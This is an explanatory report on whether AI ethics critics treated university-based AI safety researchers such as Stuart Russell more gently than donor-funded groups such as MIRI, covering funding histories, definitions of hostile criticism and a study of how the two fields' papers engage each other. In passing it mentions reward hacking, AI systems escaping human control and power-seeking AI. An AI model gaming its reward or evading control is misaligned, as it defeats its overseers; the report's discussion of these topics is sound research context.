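# How AI ethics critics received university-based and philanthropically funded AI safety researchers

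## AI ethics, AI safety and the question of who was criticised

AI ethics and AI safety are research fields that study how artificial intelligence can do harm. AI ethics researchers mostly study systems already in use and ask, for example, whether a sentencing tool treats black and white defendants alike, who is responsible for its mistakes, and whose labour and data went into it. AI safety researchers study how to keep advanced systems, including ones not yet built, from escaping human control or causing accidents or catastrophes.

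Since about 2016, some AI ethics researchers have publicly criticised the AI safety field, sometimes for its claims and priorities and sometimes for the motives they see behind it. Some of the people they criticise work at universities, such as Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook. Others work at nonprofits, institutes and online forums that depend on private donors, many of them effective altruists, who try to calculate how to do the most good. This report examines whether the critics treated the professors more gently.

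### Two fields and where they publish

AI ethics draws as much on the social sciences and philosophy as on computer science. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace it to critical theory, the social study of science and applied ethics. Its researchers tend to explain a harmful system by the institutions and past inequalities that shaped it, so their remedies include regulation and giving affected communities a say, as well as better code. The field's two main conferences, FAccT (the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society), both began in 2018. Before that, researchers met at workshops such as FAT-ML, which accepted a 2016 paper by Crawford and four colleagues on AI systems that run experiments autonomously.

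Prominent AI ethics critics include Kate Crawford, then at Microsoft Research, who wrote the 2016 *AI Now Report* with Meredith Whittaker and others; Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute; and Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face. Gebru and Mitchell wrote the 2021 "Stochastic Parrots" paper, an influential critique of large language models, with others. Melanie Mitchell, the Santa Fe Institute computer scientist who reviewed Russell's argument about advanced AI, is a different person.

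The safety field's founding arguments came from Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Both argued that a machine much more intelligent than people could cause human extinction if its goals were wrong. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and others, turned this worry into an engineering agenda of five problems. One is reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing the task. Another is scalable oversight, which concerns how people can supervise a system whose work they cannot fully check.

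*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) reports that AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. Safety papers go to general machine-learning conferences, and much of the newest work appears as preprints, blog posts, or posts on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. For comparable samples of the two fields, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took ethics papers directly from the proceedings of FAccT and AIES, but for safety they had to extend an existing collection with papers from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Readers who rely on peer review to judge work will therefore find safety research harder to assess, whatever its quality.

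AI ethics and AI safety researchers seldom write papers together. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1 percent of co-author links joined people from the same field. The division is probably less clear than that figure suggests. Roytburg and Miller sorted papers by keyword, and by the same method about half of the researchers with two or more papers had used terms from both fields. They also left out preprints, where much safety work appears first.

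### Effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk

Effective altruism (EA) took shape in the late 2000s around philosophers such as William MacAskill and Toby Ord. Its members use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good with their money and working hours. Cardiff University's *Choosing a future for humanity* (2021) recounts that researchers compared charities as a decision theorist compares options, and their early advice was to give to the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides mosquito nets. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) describes what grew up around this idea: GiveWell, which evaluates charities, 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, and the practice of "earning to give", or taking a lucrative job to donate the proceeds.

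Longtermism is the view that affecting the far future is a central moral priority. The case for it is largely arithmetical. Suppose humanity has a 1 percent chance of lasting a billion years and, if it does, a 1 percent chance of then spreading to other solar systems and lasting 100 trillion. That is a 1 in 10,000 chance of lasting 100 trillion years, which amounts to 10 billion years in expectation. An act that raised those odds by only a millionth of their value would add ten thousand expected years of civilisation, which would seem to far outweigh the benefit of distributing mosquito nets. The argument assumes that future lives count as much as present ones, that they will on the whole be good, and that people can estimate such odds and know which acts would raise them. MIT Technology Review defines longtermism as the belief that unlikely but existential threats are humanity's most pressing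 problems. This is a critic's definition, and it treats a conclusion that many longtermists draw from their view as part of the view itself.

An existential risk is a threat that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. MacAskill's examples include engineered weapons, nuclear war, AI systems that seek power, and a dictatorship that uses AI to make its ideology permanent. Critics dislike some consequences of this high threshold. The philosopher Émile Torres has pointed out that climate change is not a core longtermist cause because it probably would not kill everyone, though it threatens millions of lives. Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told MIT Technology Review that earlier scholars of obligations to future people had cared about the environment and fairness between generations, and that the EA version dropped those priorities.

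These ideas reached AI safety through argument and personal connections. If the future is as large as calculated, the few dangers that could end it matter more than nearly everything else, and Bostrom had already included machine superintelligence among them. Effective altruists drew on MIRI's early research, and Open Philanthropy, which Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz set up with his wife Cari Tuna, became the movement's largest funder of AI safety, spending $260 million on it by October 2022. Roytburg and Miller even match items on the *Concrete Problems* agenda with Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's scenarios.

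The link between AI safety and longtermism can be overstated. Reward hacking is a fault in ordinary software, and an engineer can work on it without holding any view about the far future. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh count the belief that safety researchers are uniformly committed to strong longtermism among the oversimplified stories that each field tells about the other. A critic who objects to longtermism may therefore be objecting to something that a given safety researcher does not believe.

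### From shared conferences to open quarrel, 2014 to 2026

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, the same year a group that included the physicist Max Tegmark founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The institute's first conference, in Puerto Rico in January 2015, brought AI developers together with experts in economics, law and ethics, and excluded the press so that people could speak candidly, according to the institute's *AI conference* (2015). *The Future of AI* (2015) does not include Crawford in its list of participants, but it does include Russell, Bostrom, Elon Musk and several effective altruists, along with the law professor Ryan Calo, the Yale ethicist Wendell Wallach, the computer ethics pioneer James Moor, and David Vladeck, who had recently run consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission.

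Later that year, Musk and Open Philanthropy funded a grant programme that, according to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants. Ethics scholars were among the winners. Peter Asaro of the New School received a grant to study who is liable when an autonomous system causes harm, Heather Roff received one on keeping weapons under meaningful human control, and Wallach received one on responsible innovation in autonomous machines. Russell, Bostrom and a MIRI researcher also received grants.

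None of those three projects concerned racial or gender bias, which the terms of the call may help explain. Communications of the ACM reported that priority went to work on advanced future AI, or on near-term problems whose solutions were likely to be first steps toward long-term solutions. An ethics scholar could get funding under those terms, but a study of a biased sentencing tool for its own sake would have been a poor fit.

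Open criticism came in June 2016, when Crawford published an essay in the New York Times, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* (2016). She began by naming Musk and Bostrom as people whose warnings had attracted millions of dollars, and called the worry "a distraction from the very real problems" of AI in use. Google's photo software, she wrote, had labelled pictures of black people as gorillas, and Nikon's cameras had read Asian faces as blinking. She also cited an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that software courts used to predict reoffending wrongly marked black defendants as future criminals twice as often as white defendants. She ended by writing that the loudest voices on superintelligence were "affluent white men", for whom the biggest threat was perhaps an artificial "apex predator", while for people who already faced bias the threats had arrived.

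The essay argues that talent, money and attention are finite, so whatever goes to speculative dangers is lost to people whom AI is harming now. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. It holds only if the two causes draw on the same supply, which the essay's opening paragraphs assert more than they show. The essay also remarks on who is speaking and why the danger might appeal to them, a point that would apply to a professor as readily as to a billionaire. The Future of Life Institute had made a distraction argument of its own a year before, when Tegmark said that the Terminator scenario "distracts from the real issues posed by future AI". Both sides thought that a fantasy was crowding out serious work, but they disagreed about whose fantasy it was.

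*There is a blind spot in AI research* (Crawford and Calo, 2016), published in *Nature* that October, repeated the charge that fears about the future were distracting researchers from the real risks of deployed systems. Calo had attended the Future of Life Institute's Puerto Rico conference the year before. Less than three months after the article appeared, he and Crawford were both on the programme of the institute's second conference, at Asilomar in California.

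According to the schedule in Conn's *Beneficial AI 2017* (2017), Calo spoke in the same opening session as Russell, who also sat on the organising committee. Crawford joined a panel on AI and law with Calo, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Google's general counsel, Kent Walker. Whittaker is in the group photograph. The sponsors included Open Philanthropy and Musk, and Bostrom gave a talk. Crawford had named both Musk and Bostrom. The institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017) introduced Crawford as having worked on data discrimination and the AI Now symposium. One attendee, in a recollection the institute published, said the conference offered a chance to catch up with old friends such as Wallach and Calo.

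Early contact was friendlier, at least in that critics and their targets accepted places at the same event, though it is harder to tell how much they talked to each other. Crawford and Calo sat on the law panel on Sunday morning. Saturday's superintelligence panel included Musk, Bostrom and Russell but none of the ethics critics. Wallach, Asaro and Roff, who had the longest connection with the institute, worked on machine ethics and weapons and did not lead the later criticism. Part of the apparent cooling may therefore come from a change in who was speaking for "ethics".

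From 2018 the AI ethics field had its own conferences and relied less on those of other fields. Objections also came from within existential risk research. In 2021 Kemp and Carla Zoe Cremer circulated a preprint, "Democratizing Risk", which criticised that community's reliance on one techno-utopian outlook. Kemp later said that a few funders with a particular ideology selected, knowingly or not, for ideas like their own. In October 2022 Gebru told MIT Technology Review that it was "very strange" to conclude that doing the most good meant working on artificial general intelligence, and she compared it to wanting an excuse to think about science fiction. The following month the crypto exchange FTX went bankrupt. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the effective altruism movement's biggest donors, and the collapse damaged the movement's reputation well beyond AI.

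In 2023, open letters helped bring the risk of human extinction from AI to front pages and the attention of governments. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. That October, an essay on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security (2023), treated vocabulary as a sign of allegiance, with one faction speaking of "safety" and another of "ethics". Some researchers have since tried to bring the two fields together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who call the split the "responsible AI divide", looked for problems that the fields could share, and a new professional body, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, includes both terms in its name.

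### A rough natural experiment

Critics of AI safety have complained about its donors, ideology and inward-looking community. A tenured professor seems less exposed to these complaints than an employee of a donor-funded institute, because a university pays the professor's salary and colleagues elsewhere review the work. If these complaints drive the criticism, Russell should have been criticised less than MIRI. There is also good reason to expect no difference, because the distraction argument concerns what people work on, and a professor who warns of runaway machines takes up as much public attention as anyone else, perhaps more.

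Researchers ordinarily settle such questions with an experiment, such as giving a drug to half of the patients at random so that the two halves are alike in every other way that matters. Nobody can assign professorships at random, so the next best thing is a natural experiment, in which circumstances rather than the researcher sort otherwise similar cases into groups. In the classic example, two water companies served houses in the same London streets in the 1850s, one drawing its water from the Thames above the city's sewage and the other from below it. Because their customers were alike in most other ways, the physician John Snow could compare their cholera deaths and attribute the difference to the water.

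AI safety offers a rough parallel to Snow's streets. Several people made much the same claim, that advanced AI could escape human control, during the same years and to the same critics. Some were university professors, while others wrote from an institute or a forum. If the critics were consistently milder toward the professors, academic standing would be a plausible explanation. The parallel is only rough because people choose their careers, and professors may also argue differently from forum writers.

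The people criticised are also hard to sort by affiliation and funding, because one person could fit several categories. Bostrom was an Oxford professor and the director of an institute, and in 2015 he was recommended for the largest single award in a programme that Musk and Open Philanthropy funded. Crawford's essay named him alongside Musk in its first sentence.

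## Who counts as academically based and who as philanthropically funded

Researchers count as academically based if they hold a university post or work in a university unit, whoever pays for their research. They count as philanthropically funded if private donors pay for most of it, whether or not they work at a university. Many AI safety researchers are both. Bostrom, for example, fits several categories because "professor" describes where someone works and "funded by effective altruists" describes who pays.

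Critics usually object to one kind of donor, so a more useful, narrower test is whether a researcher or centre has taken substantial money from effective altruists. Open Philanthropy clearly counts, and so does EA Funds, which pools donations from members of the movement. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is harder to place. It recommends grants mainly for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and has supported MIRI and 80,000 Hours. It has also recommended $1 million for the Signal Foundation, which runs an encrypted messaging service, and $295,000 for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank. The fund counts as effective-altruist money below because it supports so many of the same organisations. A stricter test could exclude it, which would move Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk out of the effective-altruist-funded group.

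### The Berkeley centre

Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is both academically based and philanthropically funded. Open Philanthropy paid to launch it, with a grant of $5,555,550 over five years in August 2016. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* (2016) explains why the funder wanted an academic centre. Newcomers would find it easier to learn about the subject and perhaps make a career of it, and existing researchers could give it more time. The funder also hoped that "a well-funded academic center at a major university" would secure the topic's place within machine learning and AI. It was studying how philanthropists build new fields, and its impression was that successful efforts very commonly paid for new academic centres.

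Russell was much of the attraction for Open Philanthropy, which thought him more focused on these risks than any mainstream academic of similar seniority it knew of, and noted his good reputation in the field. Founders Pledge, which advises donors on where to give, argued in *Center for Human-Compatible AI* that because AI safety was controversial, CHAI's ability to give it "academic legitimacy" was likely to be especially valuable. Founders Pledge relied on the expertise of Open Philanthropy's staff and disclosed that it had received unrelated grants from Open Philanthropy, so its judgment was not independent.

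The parallel with John Snow's water companies is weaker because Open Philanthropy chose Russell partly for the respect he already had from colleagues, whereas nobody had steered the cleaner water to healthier households. If critics later treated CHAI gently, either its university affiliation or Russell's existing reputation might explain it.

Russell's centre depended on effective altruist funding, though his professorship did not. In 2016 he had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, about $280,000 from the US military's research agency DARPA, and about $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. He had already committed most of this or soon would. He had also applied for $7 million to $10 million from the US National Science Foundation, but competition was strong and a decision was months away. Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce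 a centre without substantial new money, and it knew of no other funder likely to provide it soon. Its grant averaged about $1.1 million a year, less than the $1.5 million to $2 million that Russell thought a fully funded centre could spend in its first year.

Open Philanthropy gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI another $200,000 in November 2019 for graduate students and postdocs, according to *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* (2019) from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. In January 2021, Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $11,955,246 over five years, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021). Together with the earlier grant, these add up to about $17.7 million. *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's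 main online forum, gives a total of over $17.1 million as of June 2022. The totals probably differ because Open Philanthropy revised the amount of the 2021 grant in April 2024.

Other effective-altruist donors gave CHAI far less than Open Philanthropy did. The EA Forum entry lists nearly $780,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and over $120,000 from EA Funds. The EA Funds total includes $48,000 for research engineers, listed in *May 2021: Long-Term Future Fund Grants* (2021). By mid-2022, effective-altruist donors had therefore awarded CHAI about $18 million directly, roughly 95 percent of it from Open Philanthropy.

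Open Philanthropy's grants to the university understate its total funding for CHAI, because it also paid for work there through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a separate nonprofit that hires staff and buys equipment for university research groups. It gave BERI $250,000 to hire engineers dedicated to CHAI, because professors and students had persuaded it that the centre needed more engineering support. It also gave $705,000 for machine-learning researchers and general support, $1,126,160 for a computing cluster and a part-time administrator to run it, and $500,000 for interns. These grants total almost $2.6 million.

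*CHAI Progress Report May 2022 – May 2023* (Russell, 2023) places the centre inside the university's main AI laboratory and says that it relies on "gifts from independent donors" who share its aim. That is accurate, but the report doesn't mention that one donor gave far more than the others. It also notes that CHAI held its first government-funded workshop in October 2022, six years after its launch, with money from the National Science Foundation.

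The 2021 grant should have lasted until about the start of 2026, and there is no obvious public sign that it was renewed. Open Philanthropy has meanwhile funded other Berkeley labs. It recommended $2,587,634 over three years for computing power for Jacob Steinhardt's lab and $775,000 for a lab led by Anca Dragan, one of CHAI's founding investigators. In December 2025 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, awarded $412,500 over two years to a team led by professors at Waterloo and Carleton in Canada, according to the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025). It is no longer unusual for a professor who works on AI safety to take effective-altruist money.

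### Hard cases

The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, was part of Oxford University and received regular grants from Open Philanthropy. Its researchers were academically based, but many held fixed-term posts that lasted only as long as the grants did. The term "university researcher" covers both them and a tenured Berkeley professor, who can lose a funder and keep his job.

Oxford closed the institute in April 2024. Bostrom then set up the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, a nonprofit that received $170,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2024 and $60,000 in 2025. He was no longer academically based, though he still worked on the same subject. A critic who cared about academic standing would have had reason to treat him differently after the move, but by then critics had been targeting him for years.

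Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, where Kemp worked, is also a university unit. Tallinn co-founded it in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute in 2014, according to Longterm Wiki's *Longtermist Funders*. The centre was not in Open Philanthropy's grants database at the end of 2021. In 2024 Tallinn's fund gave $280,000 to AI: Futures and Responsibility, a Cambridge programme with ties to the centre. Whether the centre counts as effective-altruist depends almost entirely on whether Tallinn counts as an effective altruist.

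Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks. He turned to AI safety late, after he had established his reputation, so he did not owe his career to effective altruists. He founded Mila, a research institute shared by Montreal's universities, and in 2024 Jaan Tallinn gave it $4 million for a programme called Safe AI for Humanity. In 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit that develops AI systems intended to be safe by design, with backing from donors that included Open Philanthropy, Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute. He therefore works both at a university and at a philanthropically funded nonprofit.

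The Center for AI Safety in San Francisco is philanthropically funded. It is a tax-exempt charity that asks the public for donations (Center for AI Safety, *Help us mitigate AI risks*). From late 2023 to 2025, Tallinn gave it about $3.6 million and gave its advocacy arm another $3.8 million. MIRI is in Berkeley but has no connection with the university. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $1,607,000 for MIRI, of which $1,392,000 was a matching pledge that Tallinn would pay only if other donors gave too.

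The Future of Life Institute both receives grants and makes them. Open Philanthropy (2017) contributed $1,186,000 to the institute's 2015 grant programme, but Musk gave far more, and the institute's largest gift came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. It has passed some of its money on to universities, including $493,000 to the University of Southern California and $254,000 to Oregon State in a 2024 funding round for chips with built-in controls on how people use them. The institute also supported Russell before CHAI existed, and he sat on its scientific advisory board (Conn, 2016, *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*).

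The table classifies these cases by employer and by funder. It leaves out funding judged too small to matter to the recipient.

| | Substantial effective-altruist money | Little or none |
|---|---|---|
| **University post or unit** | Russell and CHAI; Bostrom's Oxford institute, until 2024; Steinhardt's lab at Berkeley; Bengio at Mila; Cambridge's existential risk centre, if Tallinn's money counts | Nearly empty. Geoffrey Hinton of Toronto comes closest |
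| **No university post** | MIRI; the Center for AI Safety; Bostrom since 2024; LawZero; the Future of Life Institute, less clearly | Safety teams at technology companies such as Google DeepMind |

Very few university-based AI safety researchers work without effective-altruist money. Hinton, an emeritus professor whose work on neural networks won a Nobel Prize, warns of extinction and built his career on Canadian government support and a job at Google, but he spent that career developing AI and turned to safety only at the end. Many university engineers study faults such as reward hacking on ordinary research grants, and some of them would count if AI safety included everyone who makes software more reliable. Few of them warn the public about losing control of AI, so critics of the field had little reason to notice them. Even the National Science Foundation's programme on safe machine learning,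 launched in 2023, drew part of its budget from Open Philanthropy.

Company teams also fit poorly into these categories. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind has neither a university post nor philanthropic funding, and critics object to the employer instead.

CHAI and MIRI both took effective-altruist money, but only CHAI was based at a university. Comparing how critics treated them is therefore a fair test of academic standing, apart from the effect of Russell's own reputation. Comparing professors with nonprofits cannot show whether critics would have been kinder to a professor who had refused the money, because there are hardly any such professors to study.

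The comparison also depends on what critics knew. A critic who thought of Russell as an ordinary computer scientist would have reacted to his title, regardless of who funded CHAI. But CHAI's funding was easy to look up. Conn announced for the Future of Life Institute in August 2016 that Open Philanthropy was the centre's main funder, and Open Philanthropy published its reasons for funding it with Berkeley's cooperation.

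### Did funders constrain university researchers?

A university post is supposed to protect people who say unwelcome things. Cremer and Kemp's "Democratising Risk" tested that protection in 2021, because Cremer worked at the Oxford institute and Kemp at the Cambridge centre. They used the term "techno-utopian approach" for a set of assumptions about humanity's enormous future and the technology that would bring it about. They wanted a wider range of people and methods to decide which risks mattered.

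In a post on the EA Forum that December, Cremer and Kemp wrote that some colleagues they had asked for comments called the criticism misplaced because the community was already diverse in its thinking and welcomed dissent. Some of the same people then tried to stop them from publishing, they wrote, largely for fear of offending funders. Those who expressed this fear were often senior scholars, and they said that criticizing leading effective altruists might put money from Open Philanthropy at risk. Cremer and Kemp did not know whether the fear was justified, but they thought that a field in which people held it could not be free either way.

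The most detailed reply came from a former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, who disclosed that he was about to start work at Open Philanthropy. He thought that Cremer and Kemp had contributed something important, and that they seemed to have found plenty of support for writing the paper but less for its arguments. He said the Oxford institute employed dozens of people and kept receiving grants, so it seemed very unlikely to lose funding over a single critical paper. The Cambridge centre had no Open Philanthropy money to lose. In years of listening to senior people in the movement, he had never heard of a funder cutting someone off for well-argued criticism, and he complained that such accusations never came with names or documents.

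Cremer largely agreed with him about the funder. She had asked the senior scholars for their evidence and found it unconvincing, and her own dealings with Open Philanthropy suggested that it would not retaliate. She objected to the people between the funder and younger researchers, who influenced those researchers' grants and jobs and had acted on the fear of retaliation whether or not it was justified. She also said the objections about poor scholarship came from effective altruists who were upset by the paper, and seemed to be more about friendship and community membership than rigour. She declined to name anyone, out of respect for their privacy.

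The two sides were partly arguing about different things. The former employee had the better case on whether Open Philanthropy punished critics, since nobody produced an example. His evidence does not settle whether researchers censored themselves, because a researcher who merely believes the funder might object may hold back a critical paper, which leaves no record of a lost grant. Cremer and Kemp's evidence for self-censorship is first-hand but anonymous, so outsiders cannot check it. Their paper was still published, and both had university jobs at the time.

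The dispute affects how to classify people because it concerns university researchers. If Cremer was right, an affiliation with Oxford or Cambridge gave researchers less independence than an outsider would assume, and a critic of AI safety might reasonably have ignored the affiliation. The argument applies less to Russell. He had tenure and a textbook, and his salary did not come from the grants that CHAI's doctoral students needed, so he was less dependent on funders than they were.

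### Who pays the critics

The AI ethics critics also differ in where they are based and who funds them. Crawford wrote her 2016 essay on white men and superintelligence while she worked at Microsoft Research. She founded the AI Now Institute at New York University in 2017 with Whittaker, who worked at Google at the time. The institute later left the university and became an independent nonprofit, with support from philanthropies such as the MacArthur Foundation. Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) has never belonged to a university. It opened in December 2021 with money from the Ford, MacArthur and Open Society foundations and the Kapor Center, a year after Google forced Gebru out.

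By the definitions above, DAIR and AI Now are both philanthropically funded, and neither is academically based today. Critics of AI safety nonprofits have usually objected to the source of the donors' money and to the donors' beliefs, since an objection to donor funding in general would apply equally to DAIR and AI Now. Gebru presented DAIR as a way to do AI research free of the large technology companies' influence, and the fortunes behind AI safety came largely from Facebook, Skype and other technology ventures. Kemp's complaint about ideological funders would be harder to bring against Ford and MacArthur, which have no comparable theory about the long-term future that a grantee might feel obliged to share.

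This distinction is sound but limited. The Ford Foundation supports work on many kinds of inequality and does not have a single answer to what matters most. But it has political commitments, and an institute that depended on it would probably hesitate to announce that algorithmic bias was a minor problem. The funding sources are also not entirely distinct, since Mitch Kapor, whose family set up the Kapor Center, made his fortune in software. Gebru herself did not think philanthropic funding was inherently safe. In a Guardian essay the week DAIR opened, she wrote that the leaders of big technology companies also controlled big philanthropy, and that antagonising a potential funder would put her colleagues' jobs at risk as well as her own. Cremer and Kemp reported a similar fear among scholars of existential risk.

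Money from AI safety donors has also begun to reach the ethics field. In 2024 Tallinn gave $75,000 to the FAccT conference. He also gave $1 million that year to the Signal Foundation, whose president was Whittaker, but the grant supported a messaging service and had nothing to do with her views on AI. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund added a Fairness Track to its annual round. Its three judges were Kasirzadeh, Gyevnár and Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, where Margaret Mitchell also works. Kasirzadeh and Gyevnár, who wrote the study of the "responsible AI divide", have therefore both advised a safety donor.

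The sums were small. The Fairness Track's judges recommended $1.8 million, just under the $2 million to $4 million that the fund had expected. The fund had expected the same range for a parallel Freedom Track, whose judges recommended $13.99 million. The $170,000 that went to Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell came entirely from the fairness judges. Only about $0.6 million of the round's $34.33 million went directly to universities. The $75,000 for FAccT was a contribution to one conference's costs, and nobody could say that FAccT would not have started without it, as Open Philanthropy could say of its money for CHAI.

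## What counts as hostility and how it has been measured

The comparison requires knowing how harshly critics responded to the safety researchers, as well as who employed and funded them. A simple count of criticisms would measure harshness badly, because it would treat a reviewer who finds a gap in Russell's reasoning the same as a commentator who accuses him of scaremongering for money, though only the commentator is hostile.

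### Claims and the people who make them

Substantive criticism targets a claim, a method or a priority, while hostile criticism attributes bad motives, a dangerous ideology or illegitimacy to the people who hold the view. The distraction argument is substantive, however forcefully a critic puts it, because it concerns how people should allocate money and attention. The main complaint in the other direction, which Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument, is also substantive. It holds that engineers struggle to turn a call for "justice" or "inclusivity" into a change to a model or its training.

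A rough way to tell criticism of what someone says from hostility toward the speaker is to imagine a different person making the same claim and ask whether the objection still applies. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, includes an example of each. One chain holds that speculative talk distracts from the analysis of present dangers, which is an objection to anyone who talks that way. Another holds that talk of existential risk reflects "male status anxiety". That objection would not apply to a woman who made the same forecast, though the forecast would be just as likely to come true.

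Hostile criticism can still be accurate. A critic who mentions that Open Philanthropy paid to launch CHAI is reporting a fact. A critic who adds that Russell warns about AI to keep the money is attributing a motive, which would need evidence about Russell and not about AI. A similar distinction applies to criticism of ideology. A philosopher who denies that future lives count as much as present ones is criticising longtermism, and longtermists can answer. A critic who dismisses a laboratory's work on reward hacking as a front for longtermism is accusing its staff of hiding their purpose.

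Published criticism often falls close to the line between substantive criticism and hostility. In a 2022 AIES conference paper quoted by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, Schopmans observed that talk of AI as inevitable was especially common among "experts who are bound to benefit from government support for AI uptake". Readers may suspect self-interest, but Schopmans doesn't claim that the experts hold this position because they stand to gain. Another researcher could test the observation by comparing what experts say with where their money comes from. The criticism is substantive, though a careless paraphrase would make it hostile.

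A remark by Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology in Berlin, is harder to classify. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), she called the Center for AI Safety's 2023 letter on extinction "openly regulatory interference". If "interference" describes the letter's effect, she was making a claim about policy, that the letter pulled lawmakers away from better rules. But "openly" suggests that she also meant its purpose. On that reading, she was accusing the signatories, many of them professors, of trying to disrupt regulation, which is mildly hostile.

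Crawford's 2016 remark that the loudest voices on superintelligence were affluent white men shows a weakness in the definitions. The remark is about people, because it would not apply to a different speaker. But she was describing a blind spot, not a bad motive or a dangerous ideology. Whether the remark is hostile depends on whether she was telling readers to discount what these men say, which would come close to calling them illegitimate. Careful readers could disagree about this, and any count of hostile criticism will include some disputable cases like this one.

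Some accusations also fit only certain targets. *Measuring the Machine* reports that critics of the 2023 letters accused notable signatories of trying to "moat out" competitors for financial gain, by using new rules to protect their companies from rivals. This is plainly hostile, but it makes little sense against someone with no company to protect. A professor may have escaped the accusation because he had no business, even if critics had no particular respect for his post.

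### Silence and refused invitations

Critics' silence is also difficult to interpret. An ethics researcher who never mentions MIRI may think its work isn't worth discussing, may never have read it, or may study an unrelated subject such as hospital software. MIRI published largely outside the conferences that ethics researchers attend, so unfamiliarity is a more likely explanation for silence about MIRI than for silence about Russell. If critics wrote more about Russell than about MIRI, they may therefore have taken him more seriously, even if much of what they wrote was negative.

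Refusing to share a platform is more pointed. A critic who declines to join a panel because they think another speaker has no legitimate place in the discussion has made a hostile judgment about a particular person or organisation. But people also decline because they are busy, so a refusal is useful evidence only when the critic has explained it. Most refusals also leave no public trace. Crawford, for example, was absent from the Future of Life Institute's 2015 conference, but she may have declined or the organisers may never have invited her.

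Accepting an invitation is weak evidence too, because groups can share a venue and still talk past one another, for example on parallel panels. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call this "compartmentalized coexistence". The 2017 Asilomar conference, with its separate panels on law and superintelligence, fits this description fairly well.

### Counting confrontation in research papers

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have made the most direct attempt so far to measure how the AI ethics and AI safety fields treat each other. The current version of their study, from October 2026, covers 3,555 papers, roughly half from each field. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. The engagement scale measures how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions, and the integration scale measures how far it combines the two fields' concerns. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted scores of 3 and 4 as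 high and sorted the papers into four modes by whether they scored high or low on each scale. They left out 19 papers whose full text they did not have.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers | Number of papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | about 96% | about 95% | about 3,370 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 1.36% | 2.71% | 72 |
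| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.19% | 2.14% | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.48% | 0.34% | 32 |

Of all the papers, 95.4 percent showed disengagement. Radical confrontation appeared in 32 papers, 26 from the ethics side and 6 from the safety side, so an ethics paper was more than four times as likely to be confrontational. About 25 percent of ethics papers mentioned AI safety, while about 40 percent of safety papers mentioned AI ethics. Among papers that mentioned the other field, 5.5 percent of ethics papers were confrontational, compared with 0.9 percent of safety papers, a gap too large to be explained by chance.

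The result supports the common impression that ethics researchers attack safety researchers more than the reverse. It also shows that open conflict is rare in formal publications, since fewer than one in ten ethics papers that mention AI safety confront it.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define "radical confrontation" as an effort mainly to discredit or delegitimise the other side, which is close to hostile criticism, but their scoring covers more than hostility. They told the language model that engagement could be critical or constructive, and that a paper should score low on integration if it adopted the other field's concerns while dismissing its positions. A courteous, well-argued rebuttal would therefore count as radical confrontation if it made no attempt to combine the fields.

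One of the study's examples shows the problem. The study lists *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), by Deborah Raji and three colleagues, as arguing that fears of losing control over AI presume abilities that deployed systems often lack. That claim accuses no one, and a safety researcher could answer it with evidence about what AI can do.

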